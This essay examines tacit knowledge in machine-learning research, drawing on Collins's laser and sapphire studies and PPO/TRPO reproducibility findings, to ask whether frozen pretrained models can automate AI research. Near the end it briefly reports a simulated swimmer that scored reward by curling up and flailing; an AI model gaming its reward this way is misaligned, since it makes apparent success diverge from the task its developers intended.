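# Tacit knowledge in machine-learning research and whether pretraining can capture it

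## Unwritten knowledge and the argument that a frozen model lacks it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, whether or not they could. Codified knowledge is recorded in a paper, a manual or a piece of code, so others can use it without meeting the person who has it. Machine-learning researchers post many papers and a lot of code online and argue about both on public forums, but they also learn a good deal from colleagues and from their own failed experiments that never appears in any of those places. How much they learn this way has become a practical question, because AI companies want language models to do this research, and language models learn largely from text.

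Several people who tried to reproduce a 2024 image-forensics paper by Rajan and colleagues got results that did not match the published ones. Through discussion in the paper's code repository, they found that they had prepared the dataset differently from the original team. When they added the missing operations, the results matched. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), which recounts the episode, surveys seven papers on telling AI-made images from real ones. Four of them had mismatches of this kind, and discussion with the original authors resolved three. Help from authors seems to matter in other areas of machine learning too. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild 255 papers without their authors' code. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), he succeeded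 with 85% where the authors helped and 4% where they did not respond, though authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist and philosopher who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. He liked to say, "We know more than we can tell," as The New York Times (2026) recalls in an article about a start-up that films laboratory work. One technician in the article, Charlie Low, was known for getting difficult experiments to succeed. The cameras showed that she was letting a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90 because she started her timer late. The extra half minute improved the experiment, but she didn't know she was doing it, so even honest notes would have left it out. In the image case, by contrast, people could describe the data preparation in a sentence once somebody asked. The sociologist Harry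 Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, based partly on whether people can state it when asked.

### What a machine-learning researcher does in a week

A researcher starts with an idea, such as a change to a model's internal design that might help it learn faster. She writes code to test it and sets the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. She starts a run, which may take minutes or weeks, and watches the plots of error or score during training. Usually something looks wrong, so she looks for the cause and runs the experiment again. At some point she decides whether the idea is worth another week.

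For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers on behalf of the research institute Epoch AI. They described much the same loop, with smaller loops inside it when an odd result halfway through an experiment sets off a new round of guesses and tests. Six of them stressed that choosing the problem and the plan matters enormously, although it takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take up most of the working day. One participant thought debugging might be 70% of his coding time, counting everything after the first failure.

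Machine-learning research code is hard to debug because faulty code often runs to the end and produces a bad result without crashing, as *Why Can't I Reproduce Their Results?* warns beginners. Matthew Rahtz planned to spend three months of his spare time reproducing a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it took him eight. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* he describes losing a couple of months to a fault in how his program rescaled rewards and pixel values. The obvious measurements looked fine, and he found the fault by asking why an unrelated change had helped more than it should have. He missed another bug for several months because he ignored a slight, unexplained fall in the program's speed. Settings he had believed in turned out to work in one run out of three.

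Rahtz mostly gained a feel for which oddities to chase, and that sounds like a textbook example of tacit knowledge. But he then wrote it up online, where it can become part of a language model's training data. He also came to think that the project had improved his engineering much more than his research judgement. Many people in the field call this judgement "taste", meaning skill at choosing which problems to work on, what to try next and which results to trust. He guessed that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them might have improved his taste more. If he was right, a learner that has only text is at less of a disadvantage than one might suppose.

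### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what it produces from a given input. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of setting them. The model receives enormous amounts of text and code, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and has to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training adjusts the weights θ so as to shrink the sum, over every position t, of

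−log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum falls whenever the model expects what people in fact wrote. A fact that has left no mark on any text cannot lower it. A fact that no one states, but that shapes what people write, can.

Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. They give it tasks with checkable outcomes, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, let it make many attempts, and adjust the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. The score comes from running the code, so the model can learn habits that nobody wrote down.

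After training, the developer normally fixes the weights and deploys the model. A frozen model still learns something within a session. When it works as an agent, it writes and runs code, and the errors, logs and scores that come back (its execution feedback) stay in its working context and affect what it does next. When the session ends, nothing remains unless the model or its user has saved notes. Updating the weights on the job could let the model keep what it learns, an ability that researchers call continual learning and that frozen models lack. According to *When Memories Get Good*, such updates tend to overwrite what the model knew before (catastrophic forgetting), or else have to be very small because a day's work yields so little useful data.

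### The argument

Put together, these facts suggest a simple argument.

1. Effective machine-learning research depends on knowledge that is not publicly written.
2. Pretraining gives a model only what its text states or implies.
3. A frozen model cannot make up the rest during its work at a useful cost.

So a frozen model cannot drive AI research by itself.

Unwritten knowledge can still be *implied* by what people did write, so the argument must show that what papers leave out is also hard to infer. The argument as it stands also overlooks reinforcement learning, which gives the model a second source of know-how before anyone freezes the weights. A defender has to add that the training tasks miss much of what research requires. *Useful cost* matters because a model that could rediscover every trick by experiment, but only by using ten times the computing power of a human team, would not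 be much of a replacement for the team.

If the argument is right, forecasts that AI systems will soon develop their own successors can come true only if models gain a new way of learning or people keep supplying the knowledge they lack. If it is wrong, one of the main reasons to expect that human researchers will remain necessary no longer applies, and the pace of automated research depends more on computing power.

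### Who argues this way, and who disputes it

The argument that text is missing comes mostly from people writing about science in general. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the physicists Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. Papers, books and patents are the tip. Lab notebooks, logs and technical reports are below the waterline and only partly accessible. The deepest layer is what survives in living memory, including most of what people know about approaches that failed, and a lab loses some of this when a postdoc leaves. Even the tip is incomplete as training material. Georgescu and Narayanamurti put the open-access share of publications in one large database at about 35%, or a bit under half when they include publishers with public AI deals. They expect a model trained on this material to capture what worked,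 but much less about why and how.

They acknowledge that nobody knows how much the missing text hurts models. They suggest training one model only on a field's successes and another on both its successes and failures, then comparing the two. Without an experiment like this, the iceberg argument shows only that text is missing, not that a model needs it.

Owen's interviews deal more directly with machine learning. Two of his eight participants said that some of their work barely appears in the published record. One spent much of his time on faults in large computing clusters, which a typical paper would not mention. The other had to work out the undocumented design of AI chips to write faster code for them. Six talked about the importance of communication, mostly informal talk within a project, and often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought. Owen concludes that training data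 lack many of the details of spreading a training run across many machines, but that it is "unclear whether this is a major obstacle". That seems a fair reading of eight one-hour conversations from 2024, in which more participants worried about the reliability of AI than about gaps in its training data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known advocate of the remaining premise, that a frozen model cannot catch up on the job. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving the next beginner written notes on her mistakes. He thinks no set of notes would ever teach anyone to play. He argues that people are useful at work because they build up context and small improvements over months, whereas a model loses what it has learned about a user's preferences when the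 session ends. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that this inability to keep learning is the bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel applied the point to AI research, calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem of learning. In 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still held that written notes between sessions would not be enough for whole jobs.

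Patel's 2025 essay is about white-collar work in general, though, and he expects text summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, which he exempts because it is already so text-based. Most machine-learning research happens in code, so this exception may cover a good part of it. But even in coding, Patel found that an agent would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. A better summary might have prevented this, but no summary would be enough in his saxophone example.

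*When Memories Get Good* disagrees with Patel at roughly this point. It proposes that long working contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together do the job of learning without any change to the weights. A reader commenting on Patel's December essay goes further, arguing that models that cannot learn continually need only speed up ordinary AI research. The commenter expects that people working with fast machines will then find continual learning sooner, perhaps doing five to fifteen years of work in one to three. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects the problem to be easier than Patel does.

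*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) disputes the argument's view of how research works. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, and repair it. Intuition helps them choose which settings to vary, but a machine can search over settings too. He puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, though he concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. His evidence is mixed. On an Anthropic test of speeding up the training code for a small language model, a model achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. On a test of further training for small open models, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the developers' own staff. Agents may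 lag on the second test because it draws more on the leading laboratories' craft, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether they lack know-how or have other weaknesses.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews that bear on how hard it would be to make up for missing knowledge. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times the mental labour. The five estimated that progress would be only about 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main constraint. These estimates do not show that unwritten know-how is unimportant, because the scenario gives each copy the skills of the person it replaces and so assumes that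 the copies have the know-how in dispute.

If experiments are the scarce resource, knowing which ones to skip is valuable, and a model without that skill would have to use up experiments to find out. One interviewee, however, doubted that past experiments offer much guidance about future directions. Interviewees also noted that the main constraint on small experiments is the time it takes to write the code, which abundant AI labour would reduce. But some techniques work only at large scale. One interviewee said that learning from human feedback may do nothing for a model the size of GPT-2 and still work on GPT-3. A frozen model could probably rediscover many small-scale tricks quickly, but no number of small experiments would reveal a trick that works only at large scale.

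## The kinds of tacit knowledge and where machine-learning research fits

People leave knowledge unwritten for different reasons. A company may be keeping a secret that it could publish, or people may have habits they can't describe because they have never noticed them. Harry Collins has studied tacit knowledge for more than fifty years, largely by watching physicists try to copy each other's experiments. His best-known cases concern a laser and a sapphire crystal.

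### A laser that nobody built from the journals

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, while a laser needs an even discharge. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser's axis. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

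Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced the laser's spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven laboratories there that had built one or were trying to, five in universities and two run by the government. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Even then they often failed at first and had to go back. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

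The written sources did not convey how important it was to keep one wire short. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) describes a builder, Bob Harrison, who knew that the leads had to be "short" and made them what he considered short, but his laser still failed until he mounted the capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Physicists later worked out the theory and put the limit at eight inches.

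Builders needed to know what did not matter, such as the exact shape of the electrodes. The source laboratory supplied equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found such precision impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

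But British universities saw each other as competitors and cooperated little. No one reported being refused a visit outright, but some hosts answered questions without volunteering anything. One said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always gives enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

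His remark makes the laser weaker evidence that some knowledge *cannot* be written down. The early articles mainly served to claim priority, and some builders thought they would have been more misleading than helpful. By 1974 a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Collins also warned that he had picked a new, experimental field, which probably suited his thesis unusually well.

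### The sapphire measurement

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these add less noise. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried and failed to repeat the measurement, and some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian figures.

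*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally measured Q. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Friction in the thread or the clamp drains energy and makes the crystal look worse than it is, so mistakes tend to give a low Q. The low value alone does not show which mistake caused it. Machine-learning code is hard to debug for much the same reason.

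In the summer of 1998 some of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without success. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because they had seen how he worked. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week they measured a high Q. One of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

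Checkhov used fine silk thread where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and he hung the crystal on a very short loop. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the usual pumping time of about two and a half hours and let him try more variations. The Glasgow physicists used to believe a figure if it stayed the same all morning, whereas Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed one. The thread also needed a little grease, so the group applied lard or copied Checkhov's other method of running the thread behind an ear. Some people's skin worked better than others', and the laboratory notebook has entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

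Some of this was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues wrote in a 1985 book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. The book also has a diagram with a very short suspension, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic. The Glasgow researchers had access to at least some of the facts but lacked a sense of how much each one mattered. A language model could have the same trouble, because the sentence about pork fat might well be in its training data with little to distinguish it from thousands of less important ones.

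Personal contact may not have been necessary, since an Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication with tungsten wire in July 1999. Collins also suggested that authors report in their papers how many months and attempts a result took at first, and how many it still took, so that others would know how long to persist.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

In his 2010 book, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit, and designers of AI agents have since borrowed his categories. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because of their relationships with one another or what they happen to have noticed. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational.

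- Concealed knowledge is what people hold back on purpose, as some laser builders did with their visitors.
- Some knowledge people take for granted. The expert assumes that the learner already has it, and the learner doesn't know to ask. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences", and Checkhov's short loop is probably an example.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can show but not usefully say, because a full description would be too complicated to speak or take in. The right amount of grease is an example.
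- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that works although nobody knows that it matters. A visitor may pick it up by imitation without either side noticing.

Collins admits that this category is a "ragbag". He includes secrets because a visitor can often learn them by watching closely, which is how people pick up other tacit knowledge too. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge (2013)* questions both the definition and the name of the relational kind. People can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because there will always be new secrets, wrong guesses about what the listener knows, and causes that nobody has discovered yet.

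Unrecognised knowledge is the hardest subtype to defend. Laser builders who copied a working model got short leads without knowing that length mattered, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether anyone *knew* anything about the leads. Collins replies that being able to do something is a way of knowing it, so a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride, even if she doesn't know how she does it. This suits the bicycle better than the laser, because a cyclist corrects herself when she starts to tip, whereas a builder who was merely copying would have copied a long lead just as faithfully. The laser still needed the short lead to work, whether or not we call it knowledge.

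Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and brain. Polanyi gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who is tipping at an angle α while travelling at speed v should steer into a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v²/α.

This formula is easy to write down, but people react too slowly to apply it while they are falling over, so they have to learn by practice. A fast enough machine could apply it. Collins also includes mental skills here. For example, a touch typist may be unable to draw the keyboard layout she uses correctly all day.

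Chess is a harder case for Collins, because grandmasters see patterns they cannot fully explain and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted that no computer would beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat them by calculating further ahead than a person can. Collins concludes that a machine can win without the human skill. He also sees no reason in principle why a machine could not play as humans do, although reproducing what a brain does in other materials might prove very difficult.

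Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding through traffic also takes collective knowledge, because a rider has to know what drivers expect, and this differs between London and Beijing. Collins's test case is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who learns the steps of a dance after seeing them once and then improvises well. Collins finds the learning believable but not the improvising, because whether a new step looks inventive or foolish depends on the partner, the place and the current fashion. He could not foresee how anyone would make this kind of knowledge explicit, though he didn't rule it out.

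Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, denies that we need a separate category of collective tacit knowledge. He thinks a social account of how people understand and interpret can explain the same abilities. If he is right, a good improviser's skill consists of habits she formed among other people, and none of it belongs to the group. That would make it easier to imagine a machine forming similar habits from enough examples, although it would not show that text provides those examples.

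Most real skills mix the kinds of tacit knowledge. The kinds also feel the same to a learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already has the skill. Collins believes this is why nobody had separated them before.

### The economists' objection

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Writing things down takes time and money, and people don't do it when they expect too little in return. A group may also rely on a "codebook", meaning documents and conventions that its members once learned and no longer cite. An outsider who sees them working without a manual may think their skill is tacit when they have memorised the manual.

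Collins's evidence partly supports this. Once the sapphire measurement had worked, he could describe most of what Glasgow had learned in a few pages. He also allows for the point about cost in his book, where he describes an old warehouseman who can find any part but could not list where everything is. Whether the firm replaces him with numbered shelves and a catalogue depends on the expense. Collins counts such knowledge as relational too.

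The effort of writing things down explains less about the subtypes where nobody knows what there is to write, because people must notice a fact before they can decide whether it is worth recording. Harrison's informants, for example, told him to keep the leads short and had no idea that he would misunderstand.

Other economists, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), made a more general reply in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* They insist that knowing facts about the world is different from having a skill. They also object to dividing knowledge into what people can codify and what they cannot, since people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* credits Duguid with identifying a problem with the codebook. If a message has to explain its own use, it must either contain everything the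 reader needs or depend on another source. Sociologists such as Collins make a similar point, taken from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule such as "do not walk too close to others in the street" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what counts as too close. Another rule could explain that, but it would need interpreting too.

A forgotten codebook should be less of an obstacle for a language model than for a newcomer, because the model was probably trained on the old textbooks that insiders no longer mention. Recording work is also cheaper now. A laboratory in the 1970s would have needed someone to stand by with a notebook, while a computer can log every command at almost no expense. The economists' objection therefore seems to describe much of machine learning quite well, but it does less to explain why a researcher who has read the right sentence may still fail to see its importance.

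### Sorting machine-learning know-how

Collins's definitions carry over to machine learning fairly directly, as the examples below show.

| Know-how | Main kind | Why it is unwritten | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares of web pages, code and books in a company's training data | Relational: concealed | Competitors could use it | Disclosure |
| A default that everyone in a group assumes | Relational: taken for granted | Authors think readers do the same | A question from an outsider |
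| A choice in the code that its author never noticed | Relational: unrecognised | Nobody knows that it matters | The code itself, or a test that changes the choice |
| The reading of a loss curve | Ostensive and somatic | Experts judge at a glance, and words describe the shapes poorly | Many curves with known outcomes |
| A sense of what counts as a good problem | Partly collective | Standards belong to a community and change | Taking part, and perhaps reading its arguments |

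Publishing a data mixture may still leave out part of the recipe, even though the mixture seems the simplest case because a short list of percentages would reveal it. A company might take for granted how it filtered the web pages and not think to mention it. The image-forensics researchers lacked a similar detail until they asked.

Laser builders usually had to visit a laboratory to see the short lead, but anyone who downloads a program gets all its settings, including the ones its author never thought about. These unnoticed settings are codified knowledge, even though no text explains that they matter. Someone who rewrites the program from the paper alone will probably lose them. If a setting appears often in public code, a language model trained on that code may reproduce it by default, much as the laser builders copied the short leads.

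A loss curve is a plot of a model's prediction error as training goes on. A sudden spike may be harmless, or it may mean that the run is ruined. Researchers can write down some rules for telling the two apart, such as how high a spike must be before someone should step in. Beyond those rules, they rely on judgment like that of the Glasgow experimenter, who could tell from the band of grease on a crystal that there was probably not quite enough. He couldn't state the right amount, but he could have shown a newcomer several crystals and said which were good. The equivalent in machine learning would be a collection of old loss curves with notes on what happened next. Companies could assemble one if they kept the records, so a model might still be able to learn this skill even though it is hard to describe.

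Research judgement is harder to place, because people use the term for at least two abilities. One is guessing which ideas will work. Experiments determine whether an idea works, whatever the community thinks, so this ability is not collective in Collins's sense. The other is knowing which results colleagues will find interesting or convincing, which depends on a community whose standards change. A company that wants a better model may care mostly about the first. A learner could then be useful in automated research without fully sharing the field's sense of what is interesting, although it would still have to choose among far more ideas than anyone could test.

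### Whether the body matters

Much of the tacit knowledge in biology is clearly bodily. According to The New York Times, a biologist may make thousands of minor decisions in a day, such as whether to flick a tube by hand or leave it on a vibrating platform. A start-up that films laboratory work tracks the lot numbers of glove boxes, in case fumes from the gloves affect the results.

Machine learning seems to have almost nothing of this sort. Researchers act through a keyboard, and a computer can store each command, code change and result. Someone else can run the same program without Fred's skin or Charlie Low's late timer. The people who install and repair the computers use their hands, but their work is a small part of the research. On this view, most unwritten knowledge in the field is relational, and people could write down any piece of it. The first premise of the argument about frozen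 models would still be true, but would describe current habits and commercial secrecy more than any lasting limit. A company could capture much of this unwritten knowledge by training a model on its own code and logs. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins finds relational knowledge less interesting theoretically than the collective kind. Relational knowledge may well be the most important kind for anyone trying to automate machine learning.

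The case against this view is that Collins's definition of somatic knowledge covers the brain as well as the hands. A researcher who glances at a dozen plots and goes straight to the one that looks wrong is using the same sort of skill as a chess grandmaster. If she stops that run, her logs will record the stop, but not what caught her eye or which other plots she looked at and decided to ignore. So machine-learning research may involve a good deal of somatic knowledge in Collins's sense, even though it involves very little muscular skill.

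Even so, this would not help the frozen-model argument much. Collins thinks that the limits of the human body and brain have "little or no bearing" on what machines can do. Chess supports him, but it is an unusually favourable example because Deep Blue had the exact rules and could examine enormous numbers of positions quickly, whereas a large training run may take weeks. A model without the expert's eye would have to learn from records of many past runs or use computing power on new ones. The somatic part of machine learning would then be a matter of computing power and data, and a model with access to a laboratory's records would have a considerable advantage over one trained only on public text.

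Collective tacit knowledge is the only one of the three kinds that Collins could not foresee anyone making explicit, and in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) he denies that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation. His comments on the biology start-up suggest where this might matter. He was optimistic about recording molecular biologists because their field has settled many of its basic questions, but he doubted that recordings would reveal much in fields where scientists disagree even about which experiments will show something important. Machine learning has plenty of routine work that resembles the mature parts of biology, but researchers at its frontier have this kind of disagreement. Complete logs would probably reveal a laboratory's settings and defaults well before its reasons for choosing one project over another.

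## What machine-learning papers leave out and how often they can be reproduced

Between 2017 and 2022, several groups measured how much a laboratory's settings and defaults matter in reinforcement learning. They found that choices missing from a paper could change a result more than the idea the paper was about. Most of these choices were already in public code, so the studies are better evidence that papers are incomplete than that the missing knowledge is inaccessible.

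### Two algorithms that learn from reward

Much of the evidence concerns two algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each trains a policy, a neural network that takes in a situation, such as the position of a simulated robot's joints, and gives a probability to each possible action. The program runs the policy for a while and records the rewards. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. An action's advantage is how much more reward it led to than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

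The danger is a step that is too large. The records come from the old policy and are a poor guide to one that behaves very differently, so a bad update can undo earlier progress. Both algorithms therefore keep track of the ratio

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where π_old(a|s) is the probability that the old policy gave to action a in situation s, and π_new(a|s) is the new policy's probability for the same action. Both try to raise the average of ρA, where A is the advantage. TRPO does so under a constraint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, must stay below a fixed limit. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation. PPO drops it and raises the average of

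min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

instead, where "clip" holds ρ within the range given. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and an action turned out well. Making the action more likely improves the total until it is 20% more likely than before, and after that brings no further gain.

PPO was simpler than TRPO and usually scored higher, and people credited the clipping. PPO became one of the field's standard tools, and developers later used it to train chatbots from human feedback.

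### One algorithm, several scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The runs differed only in their seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Averaging them in two groups of five produced two learning curves whose difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). A single split is limited evidence, since there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two fives. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's group reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer. With so few seeds, readers could not easily tell an improvement from luck.

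The group also compared three public versions of TRPO, using the same hyperparameters in each. On HalfCheetah the versions scored 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the version that had scored 205 did best, with 2,828 against 2,674 and 1,303 for the other two. No version was best on both tasks, so a newcomer could not solve the problem by finding out which one was best overall.

Hyperparameters that papers do report can cause just as much trouble, because they depend on one another. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with a policy network of two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units, a size that other researchers commonly used. Henderson and colleagues thought that the larger network might need a different learning rate or clipping range. A researcher who copied the network from one paper and the learning rate from another could end up with a program that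 barely learned.

### Where PPO's advantage came from

OpenAI's standard PPO program did several things that the PPO paper did not describe, or mentioned only in passing. For example, it divided rewards by a running measure of their spread and gradually lowered the learning rate. The standard TRPO program did not do these things. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine such additions. To test how much of PPO's lead over TRPO these additions explained, they removed them from PPO, put similar ones into TRPO, and trained at least 80 networks for each score below.

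| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Humanoid, a simulated person learning to walk, the standard PPO program scored 220 points higher than the standard TRPO program, so anyone comparing the two would have concluded that PPO was the better algorithm. When both had the additions, TRPO scored 224 points higher. On Walker2d, the additions raised PPO's score by 557 points, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score by 242 points with the additions and lowered it slightly without them.

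The comparison slightly favoured TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions but gave PPO the combination in OpenAI's code. This advantage doesn't explain their other results as easily. When they removed clipping from PPO but kept a tuned set of additions, it scored close to the full algorithm on Hopper and Humanoid, though lower on Walker2d. They also found that clipping did not keep the ratio within its range. At the start of each update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does not limit the first step, which can be as large as the optimiser makes it.

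The written idea still made some difference. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program in which they could switch more than 50 choices on and off, and trained more than 250,000 networks on five simulated bodies. Almost nothing learned when every choice was picked at random, so they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, holding the rest at values that worked. For each option they reported roughly the score a researcher could expect from the best of 20 tries. PPO's objective beat the alternatives tested on four of the five bodies, though TRPO was not one of those alternatives.

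Papers rarely mention the size of the starting weights in the policy network's last layer, but reducing it alone raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. When these weights start about a hundred times smaller than usual, the simulated body's first movements are small and much the same in every situation.

Other findings would have been hard to guess. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on two bodies but clearly hurt performance on a third, and Andrychowicz and colleagues were not sure why. The original PPO code includes a second kind of clipping that the paper does not mention, and it made results worse. Many choices hardly mattered, so a researcher who knows which five of the 50 to worry about can work much faster than one who knows only what the 50 are. Builders of the TEA laser also struggled to tell which details mattered.

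### Thirty-seven details

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) tries to list every detail needed to reproduce PPO. It describes a version built from scratch that matched the official program's results on Atari games and simulated robots. The new version needed 13 details for all tasks, nine more for Atari games, nine for robots, five for networks with a memory, and one for games in which the player presses several buttons at once.

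One of the 13 is epsilon, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the optimiser, the routine that turns errors into changes to the weights. PyTorch, the library many people would use to rewrite PPO, sets it to 0.00000001 by default, while OpenAI's program used 0.00001. The paper does not mention the value, and it was not one of the program's settings, so a careful reader of the paper would have had no reason to ask about it.

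The team also had to decide which official program to copy, because OpenAI had revised the code several times. The version used for the paper scored about 275 on the game Breakout, a later one scored 114, and the last one scored 409. They chose the last and copied it faithfully, including what they considered a mistake in how it handled games that ran out of time.

All of this was public, but it was hard to read. The code that set PPO's starting weights was in a folder named after another algorithm. The ICLR Blog Track post attributes this to the usual practice of dividing a program into many files, which lets engineers work on one part without understanding the others. But a researcher who needs to know every choice has to search them all. Similar problems arose when PPO was used to train language models. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*,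 went through the code for OpenAI's 2019 work on training language models from human feedback and again found important details that people often overlook.

These 37 details are mixed evidence for the argument about frozen models. The PPO paper alone was not enough to reproduce PPO's results, but a determined group was able to put nearly all of the missing knowledge on a web page, with a link to the code for each item. A language model trained on that page and on the popular PPO programs starts from a better position than a student with only the original paper. Most algorithms have no such page, though, and this one appeared almost five years after the PPO paper.

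### Faults that raise no error

Like many bugs in machine-learning code, a wrong epsilon may show up only as a disappointing score, because the program still runs. Someone testing a new idea doesn't know what score to expect, so she can't easily tell whether the idea or the code is at fault.

Failed training can also look successful. On a simulated swimming task, Henderson and colleagues found that a body could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. The learning curve rose as if training had succeeded, and only the videos showed that the body had not learned to swim.

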